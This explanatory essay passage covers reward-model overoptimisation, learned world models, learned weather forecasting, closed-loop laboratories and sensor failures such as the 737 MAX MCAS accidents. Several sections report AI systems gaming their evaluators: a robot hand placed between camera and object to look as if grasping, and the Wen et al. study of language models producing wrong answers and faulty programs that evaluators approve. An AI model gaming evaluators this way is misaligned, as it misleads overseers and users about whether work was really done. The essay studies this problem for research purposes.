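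Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. In one version of the experiment, they generated n answers to a question and kept the one that the small model scored highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

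The researchers described the strength of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, relative to an average answer, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen here only to show the shape, the curve gives:

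| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The small model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

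Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape in the table above, fitted about equally well.

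Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M, though in some settings they couldn't distinguish it from growth with ln M.

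If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. This suggests that developers can't optimise as hard as they like just by buying more labels.

Collecting labels throughout training helps. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. New comparisons let people see what the policy has started doing and rate it lower. A world model benefits from recordings of the latest policy for the same reason.

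Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and leave tests with human preferences to future work. These experiments therefore show how a reward model departs from its labels, but not how the labels themselves can be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and give the example of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

### The hand in front of the camera

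The robot hand comes from the same project as the *Pong* agent. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluators as if the robot had grasped the object.

A robot can learn to look as if it is grasping an object without having a concept of deception. While trying out movements, it sometimes puts its hand in front of the object, which is much easier than grasping it. On a flat screen this looks like a grasp, so people prefer the clip, and training makes the movement more common.

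The evaluators judged honestly after the event, but what they saw on the screen looked the same whether or not the hand had grasped the object. More evaluators watching the same screen would have made the same mistake, and a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would have reproduced it. OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera or a touch sensor in the fingers might also have worked, since either would respond differently to a real grasp.

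### Do people become worse at spotting errors?

Language models can exploit the limits of their evaluators too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to examine and test it.

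For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training:

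| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on them after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

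In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this evidence. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They report that the software cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly from those examples, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

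Chandna and colleagues then corrected the bugs and used a newer language model in the experiment with general preferences, and training now appeared to improve accuracy greatly. They repeated only this one of the three experiments, so they didn't retest the result for programs, though the reward in that experiment was designed to imitate hasty human checking. They say they aren't questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

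Wen's figures are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. But the bug suggests that people are most likely to approve of incorrect outputs when a task is too hard for the model or its inputs lack the necessary information, because the model can then earn more reward only by appearing to succeed. The same may have happened with the robot hand if grasping was hard to discover by trial and error.

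### What people can judge better than instruments

Someone has to decide what counts as success before a sensor can measure it. To train a simulated robot to do a backflip, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded rotation, height and speed. The robot learned to flip, but no instrument measures elegance, and its flips were less elegant than those of a robot trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

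People can also recognise progress that a score does not reward. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward to learn from. Human evaluators gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to combine human judgement with measured outcomes. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, a network builds a reward from health measurements, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts how the network combines those measurements. A small amount of human feedback sets the goal, and most of the learning comes from the measurements. This seems sensible, although an assistant might learn to target satisfaction itself if praise raises it more easily than exercise does.

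### Can people repair a world model without a robot?

The humanoid that learned to make a box teleport into its hand exploited an error that anyone could have seen in the predicted video. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also co-wrote *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, want to use people's ability to spot such errors. In *RENEW* (2026), they propose showing people two predicted events and asking which is more physically realistic.

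An evaluator's judgement can depend on how the question is worded. An evaluator asked which path through a maze is *better* may choose one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and so reinforce the error. Asking which path is more *realistic* should lead the evaluator to reject it.

RENEW uses the same formula as a reward model, but replaces the score with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to each event. For a single step, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is then

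P(A) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the world model's probabilities for the two events. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the box jumping into the hand and 0.2 to the box staying on the table. It then predicts only a 20 per cent chance that a person will find the second event more realistic. When the person does choose it, training makes the jump less likely and staying put more likely.

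To avoid wasting questions on things the model already predicts well, RENEW trains three copies of the model and asks more often about situations where they disagree. After each round of answers, it measures the disagreement again. In the main repair test, each copy had first learned from 500 recorded moves in small mazes. The researchers then compared 1,600 answers about situations chosen this way with 1,600 about situations chosen evenly:

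| Correct predictions | 5×5 maze | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Situations chosen evenly | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

In the 10×10 maze, RENEW cut the error rate from 12.4 to 2.8 per cent. At the speed of Christiano's evaluators, a person could give 1,600 answers in roughly one and a half to two hours. Choosing situations by disagreement isn't always better, though. When each question had two candidate predictions, choosing situations evenly gave lower errors on both continuous control problems that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried, a car climbing a hill and a swinging two-part arm.

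Building a model from nothing takes far more preferences. In the small grid puzzles, it took about a million to match what a model learned from 1,000 real moves. A preference identifies only the closer of two guesses, without showing exactly what happened as a real move does. At three to five seconds each, a million answers would take between 830 and 1,390 hours.

The biggest limitation is that no people took part. Software that knew the puzzle's true rules supplied every answer and always chose the prediction closer to the truth unless the two were equally close, so the results show what perfect judges could achieve. Real people would probably spot a box that teleports, but not a wrong stopping distance for the warehouse cart. A stop in 0.34 m and a stop in 0.51 m both look natural, but the cart hits the wall only in the second case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept this and aim their method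 at obvious violations. An error that all the copies share may also produce no disagreement between them, in which case nobody will be asked about it.

### When does a person's judgement count as a check?

One way to decide whether a person's answer is a grounding check is to ask whether it would probably have changed if the fact had been different but their expectations had stayed the same. A customer's report of a bruised pear passes this test, because a customer who bites into a sound pear won't report a bruise. An operator's rangefinder reading also passes, because the operator will read 0.34 m if the cart stops there. The packer's approval of the planned grip fails, and so does the verdict of the people watching the robot hand, although they gave it afterwards.

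By this standard, people's preferences between predicted events aren't a grounding check. No robot reached for the box, so the real box couldn't have influenced the answer. The person is reporting a belief about how boxes behave. That belief is unusually good because it draws on a lifetime of handling objects, and it doesn't share the world model's errors, so it is useful for removing absurd predictions before anyone risks a robot. But if the person is wrong about an unfamiliar material, their answer will add the mistake to the model, and only a real trial can reveal it.

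Many judgements fall between these cases, and their value can be calculated. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and evaluators approve 80 per cent of the correct ones. If they approve wrong programs at the rates Wen reports, an approved program would be correct 73 per cent of the time before training and 63 per cent afterwards. If people approved fake grasps as often as real ones, their approval would not change the probability that a grasp was real.

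Engineers can calibrate a human judge as they would an instrument, by mixing in attempts whose results they already know from a touch sensor or a full set of tests and counting how many failures the judge approves. They would have to repeat this during training, because a policy that learns from a judge's approval will tend to produce failures that the judge can't see.

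## What do measurements add to scientific models built from records?

Calibrating a judge requires measured results, which are often scarce, but weather forecasting has plenty. Satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft measure the atmosphere all day, and models trained on the archived measurements now often beat the physics-based models that weather services spent decades building. Because these trained models never act on the weather, they are the best example of learning about the physical world from observation alone.

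### How forecasters turn measurements into an archive

Raw measurements are hard to learn from because they are plentiful over Europe but sparse over the Southern Ocean, and because satellites measure radiation rather than temperature. Most learned weather models therefore train on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics model. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the weather for every hour since 1940 on a global grid with points about 31 km apart.

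To make a reanalysis, the physics model produces a short forecast, and software then moves the forecast towards what the instruments measured. For a single temperature, the correction is

corrected = forecast + K × (measured − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²)

where σ_f and σ_m are the typical errors of the forecast and the instrument. Suppose the forecast is 12.0°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 0.5°C reads 13.5°C. K is then 0.8, and the corrected temperature is 13.2°C. The physics model starts its next short forecast from there. Real systems correct millions of values together, so a warm reading in one town also raises the estimate for a nearby valley with no thermometer.

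A reanalysis therefore combines sensor readings with output from a physics model. Its values come largely from the model where instruments are sparse, and most of the rainfall in ERA5 comes from the model too. A forecasting model trained on ERA5 could learn an error in that rainfall and still score well against ERA5, much as the warehouse cart's model matched a simulator that used the same friction value. Comparing forecasts with individual rain gauges and weather stations avoids this problem.

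### How good the learned forecasters are

A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts its state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Forty years of reanalysis at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states, and almost every one serves as the correct answer for a forecast made from an earlier state.

The leading systems produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) calculates as

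CRPS = (1/M) Σ|X_m − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ|X_m − X_m′|

M is the number of forecasts, X_m is one of them and y is what happened. The first sum measures the average error, and the second, over every ordered pair of forecasts, gives credit for admitting uncertainty. Lower scores are better. Here are two ensembles for tomorrow's temperature, both centred on 16°C:

| Four forecasts | Score if it turns out 16°C | Score if it turns out 20°C |
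|---|---|---|
| 15, 16, 16, 17 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 13, 15, 17, 19 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

The confident ensemble scores slightly better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. Over many days, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. DeepMind described a successor in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) and released it that November as WeatherNext 2. Google reports that the newer model beats its predecessor on 99.9 per cent of variables and lead times up to 15 days.

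ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that adding layers that keep the model's outputs within physically possible limits substantially improved its rain forecasts. So some hand-written knowledge still helps, even with decades of data.

Checking forecasts against measurements matters because a forecast can look realistic and still be wrong. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) shows a forecast that still looks realistic, with no visible blurring, 60 days ahead. But small errors in the starting state grow so quickly that nobody can predict where a particular storm will be that far ahead.

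Most of these systems still need a conventional forecasting system to turn the latest measurements into a starting state. *Aardvark weather* (2024) introduced a model that takes the measurements directly. It had lower errors than operational physics-based forecasts for several variables and lead times, even though it used about a tenth of the observations that operational systems use and a coarse grid with points up to about 157 km apart. A version published in *Nature* in 2025 also gave useful forecasts for individual weather stations up to ten days ahead.

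Aardvark learned partly from ERA5, so it is independent of conventional forecasting only when it makes a prediction. In late 2024, Mihai Alexe and colleagues at ECMWF avoided that dependence with GraphDOP, which uses only measurements, both to learn and to start its forecasts. They report useful forecasts up to five days ahead. A physics-based reanalysis therefore makes learning easier but isn't strictly necessary.

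### Why watching is enough for the weather

Sensors throughout the atmosphere allow every weather forecast to be checked within days. If a model forecasts fog badly in November, measurements will publicly expose its errors many times before December. A phone-packing robot, by contrast, has to pack a phone to get each result.

Forecasts also don't change the weather, and nobody chooses tomorrow's pressure over Iceland as the warehouse operators chose a grip. Records can answer a forecaster's question because it is about seeing: what will follow from today's weather? Whether spraying particles into clouds would bring rain is a question about doing, and records of past spraying would have the same problem as the gripper's records if pilots had sprayed only the most promising clouds.

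Records can still be too short. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest hurricanes from a learned forecaster's training data and found that it could not then predict storms of that intensity. It did better when its training data included similar storms from another ocean. The cart's log had a similar gap, with no stop from 3 m/s, but the weather will eventually produce the missing case.

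### Can a model predict experiments from the literature?

Scientific papers are also records of measurements, but each describes a different experiment, and scientists publish only some of their results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model can predict from such papers. Their benchmark, BrainBench, contains 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but not the background or methods.

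Instead of asking the language models for written answers, the researchers used the probability each model gave to each word to measure how surprising it found each version, and counted the less surprising one as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 per cent and 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Counting only the answers from people with the most expertise in the topic raised the human score to just 66.2 per cent.

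The models probably hadn't memorised the answers. They did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to be in their training data, than on later ones. A small model trained only on literature that excluded the test papers also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too. They were right more often when the gap in surprise between the two versions was larger.

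However, BrainBench only partly tests prediction. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and may describe the background so that it leads up to that result. A model could pick up these hints without being able to forecast an experiment nobody has run. Choosing between two results is also easier than working out the possible results.

A test on unpublished results would be better, but there doesn't seem to be one for neuroscience yet. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a small one in AI research. Its system predicted whether a new idea would beat an existing method, and was right for 63.6 per cent of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. The test was small because expert researchers had to implement each idea to find the right answer, which took 103 hours on average.

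Social science has had better results. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects in a set of American survey experiments. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies but low for field experiments, where researchers measure what people do outside a survey. Surveys ask people to respond to text, which may be why a model trained on text predicts their results so well.

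The natural sciences look much harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. Some questions were multiple-choice, while others required a number or a description. Models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

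The experts, however, were better at judging which results they could predict. They rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on the most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of their ratings of predictability or confidence. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

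This seems to contradict BrainBench, where the models' confidence was a useful guide. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, while Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities and warned that asking in words may be less reliable. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from how confidence was measured.

### A laboratory that returns its results to the model

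When a model can't predict the result of an experiment, it can propose the experiment so that the result can be measured. In a *closed-loop laboratory*, a model designs experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the model uses the measurements to design the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced one built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

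Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Biologists break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, that contains their protein-making machinery. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. GPT-5 had to find the recipe with the lowest cost per gram for a protein that glows green. An instrument could measure the yield from the protein's light.

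As Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain, each plastic plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each. The plate also held known amounts of the purified protein, which let the software convert brightness into grams per litre. There were six rounds over six months:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
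| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, the best published recipe, and improved DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little apart from new results |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide by human experts for choosing between designs |

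(The paper gives the total as 29,527 recipes, though the rounds add up to 28,008.)

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. Both costs use the same ingredient prices, but the $698 comes from another laboratory's published figures, and Smith and colleagues don't report making that recipe themselves.

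Not all of the saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new recipes used less of both, but according to the methods section, the standard protocol set those amounts, which were the same in every reaction. Based on the published costs, that change alone would have lowered the cost to roughly $560 per gram if the yield had stayed the same. However, using less lysate and DNA might well have reduced the yield, and GPT-5's recipes raised it.

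### Did the feedback cause the improvement?

Only round 0 ran without feedback, and no later round included a comparison group in which GPT-5 had the same tools and ingredients but no results. The largest improvement came in round 3, when almost everything else changed too and GPT-5 could by then read the recipe it was trying to beat.

Round 1 is cleaner evidence because the main change was that GPT-5 had the results from round 0. It found cheaper recipes with similar yields. Luck from extra attempts can't explain this, because round 1 tested fewer than a quarter as many recipes. The team had also improved some of the stock solutions, though, so the comparison isn't perfect.

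In rounds 0 to 2 of the experiment, a second language model, playing a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4 after the team stopped using the scores. Scoring designs in advance had no clear value here, whereas the measurements identified cheaper recipes in every round.

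Measurements also exposed problems with the laboratory itself. In round 0, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe often gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40 per cent of the average on some plates. The team changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the median spread fell to 17 per cent.

Even accurate measurements apply only to the conditions of the test. The robots did most of their tests in tiny wells, but the $422 figure comes from larger tubes, where the mixture probably gets more oxygen. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the lowest yield in the wells, 0.29 grams per litre, tied for the highest in the tubes. If the team had searched using only the wells, they could have rejected this recipe. When they tried one of the other recipes on twelve proteins, only six reached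 a yield high enough to see on a standard test.

The gripper's problem also arises in interpreting these results. In round 5, recipes with an ingredient called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without, and GPT-5 concluded that spermidine helps. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes contained spermidine, and may have added it to recipes that were better for other reasons. Adding it to a random half of otherwise identical recipes would show whether spermidine itself raises the yield. Smith and colleagues say that GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

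### Did A-Lab discover new materials?

Estimating the amount of protein from brightness is fairly simple when the same plate includes samples with known amounts. A more famous closed-loop laboratory had to interpret a much more complicated measurement, and chemists have disputed its results ever since.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Software chooses a recipe based on earlier literature, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. An instrument then measures how the product scatters X-rays, and an algorithm uses the pattern to check whether it is the intended compound. If not, the software tries another recipe. In late 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

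The targets came from computer predictions of stable crystals. In a crystal, layers of atoms repeat at a fixed spacing d, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly at an angle θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ

The positions and heights of the peaks in a diffraction pattern depend on the crystal structure. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern a candidate structure would produce, then adjust the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. This method is called Rietveld refinement. Different structures can produce nearly the same pattern, so a close fit doesn't prove that the candidate is correct.

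Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their clearest example is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. In the predicted crystal, the two metals take up fixed positions, so layers containing nickel alternate with layers that have none. The nickel layers are 4.20 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives θ = 10.6°, which puts a peak at 21.1° on the usual 2θ scale. If the metals are mixed at random, the layers are all alike on average, and reflections from neighbouring layers cancel this peak.

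The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°, so A-Lab's powder seems to lack the ordered arrangement that would have made it a new material. It seems to be a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The proportions were right, since the spacing of the atoms fits a mixture with about a quarter nickel.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that they count as claimed successes, leaving aside seven partial ones:

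| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

For some compounds, a better fit wouldn't have helped. One target contained tin and antimony in a particular order. The two elements have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals give patterns so similar that even a perfectly working instrument might not distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues think A-Lab had made a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

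They trace many of the errors to a search for confirmation. An algorithm that checks only whether the target fits the pattern may accept the target even when a mixture of familiar compounds would fit better. In a closed loop, this mistake also ends the search for a better recipe, because the software stops looking once it records a success.

The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, which lost some detail, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive.

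A-Lab's leaders replied soon after the criticism began. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of them, accepted that a person could do a better refinement than A-Lab had. But he offered further evidence that the products contained the right elements, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, then reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

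The correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty but defends most of the identifications. Novelty and identification are separate issues, since A-Lab could have made a compound that had the intended composition but was already known to chemists. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as making an ordered crystal, because a disordered version has the right elements in the right proportions but not the predicted structure.

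Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every result against known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients, and claiming a new compound only if it fits the X-ray pattern better. When X-rays can't distinguish the candidates, as with tin and antimony, the laboratory needs a different kind of measurement.

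## When do sensors mislead?

The X-ray instrument at A-Lab seems to have worked properly, but chemists disagreed about which powders it had measured. A person or a program has to interpret a sensor's readings, and any interpretation depends on assumptions about the instrument and everything connected to it.

The warehouse cart's software made such assumptions when it expected to stop in 0.34 m, stopped in 0.51 m and lowered its estimate of the friction coefficient μ from 0.6 to 0.4. A speedometer that reads too low would explain the stop equally well. If it works by counting turns of a wheel, this could happen because a mechanic has fitted wheels that are 22 per cent larger without changing the settings. Brakes that take 0.085 s to lock the wheels would also produce the same stop:

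| Explanation | μ | True speed | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Time over the last metre before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 0.4 | 2.00 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.51 s | 0.50 s |
| Larger wheels | 0.6 | 2.45 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Slow brakes | 0.6 | 2.00 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.42 s | 0.50 s |

Timing the stop distinguishes the slippery floor from the faulty speedometer, but a time of 0.42 s also fits slow brakes. To check whether the brakes are slow, the engineers could mark a metre of floor just before the braking point and time the cart across it. They would need an electronic timer, because a person with a stopwatch could easily be wrong by more than 0.09 s.

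The wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for a long time. If the software attributes the discrepancy to the floor when the wheels are the cause, it will still predict every stopping distance correctly, because its errors in speed and friction cancel at any speed. But the cart will travel faster than its displayed speed and hit anything in its way with 50 per cent more energy than expected. If it shares its friction estimate with other carts, they will all brake too early.

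### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. A hypothesis predicts a reading only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. *The Duhem-Quine Thesis and Underdetermination* sets out the logic, which for the cart looks like this:

Suppose a learned model's hypothesis and three auxiliary assumptions together imply a particular sensor reading. If the sensor gives a different reading, then the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

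H is the hypothesis that μ is 0.6. The other assumptions are that the speedometer is right (A₁), the brakes lock at once (A₂) and the rangefinder is right (A₃). O is a stop in 0.34 m. Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief despite any evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs.

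Astronomers have met this problem twice with planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they tried the same approach and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

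Engineers usually have an advantage over those astronomers because they can test many of their assumptions separately. Some explanations are also more likely than others. If the floor is wet one day in 20 and someone fits the wrong wheels one day in 1,000, a wet floor is about 50 times as likely to be the cause of a long stop. A wet floor is then a sensible first guess, but software that always treats it as the cause relies on the speedometer never failing.

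### The angle-of-attack sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX airliner, to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although every 737 MAX had two (House Transportation Committee, 2020). The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When it was high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, which gave the pilot's controls the heavier feel that regulations required. MCAS was hand-written software, not a learned model, but a learned policy could make the same mistake of relying on one sensor.

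On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that technicians had installed a replacement sensor on the left side the day before, and its reading differed from the right sensor's by 21 degrees. The FAA (2020), the American regulator, quotes the official Indonesian findings that an earlier repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated and nobody had noticed.

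The aircraft's computers could detect a broken circuit in a sensor, but they labelled this reading "valid" because a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor still sends a normal electrical signal. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots corrected this with a switch, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same fault, the crew had switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA found that erroneous data from one sensor had activated MCAS in both accidents.

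The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional gauge.

Other sensor data helped expose the fault. Within a week of the first crash, investigators had shared a flight recorder analysis showing strange angle-of-attack readings and unusual tail movements. The two conflicting angle-of-attack readings were also available during the flight, but MCAS didn't compare them before it acted.

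Boeing's revised software compares the readings from the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The software can't tell which sensor is wrong, so this remedy suits only a function that the pilots can manage without. The threshold has to allow for ordinary differences between the two sides of the aircraft, so an error of 4 degrees could go undetected. Boeing therefore also limited how far MCAS can move the tail, so that the pilots can keep control even if it acts on a bad reading.

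The sensor's repair manual now requires an independent calibration test at the end of a repair, to check that the repair hasn't introduced an error. Before the aircraft returned to service, airlines also had to hold each vane at known angles and confirm its readings. A test of this kind already existed for newly installed sensors. Investigators tried it on a sensor with a known error (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), and the FAA says they confirmed that it works. The investigators couldn't establish whether technicians had carried it out properly on the Lion Air aircraft.

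### When several sensors share a fault

Software that reads three sensors can go with the majority, but this can make matters worse if two fail together. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France for a test flight. Workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered at least two of the three, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The water froze at altitude and locked two vanes in place, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees according to the French investigators' report, as quoted by Code7700. The two readings agreed closely and were normal for cruising, so the crew had no reason to doubt them. The pilots later slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed protection, which the frozen sensors had disabled, and lost control.

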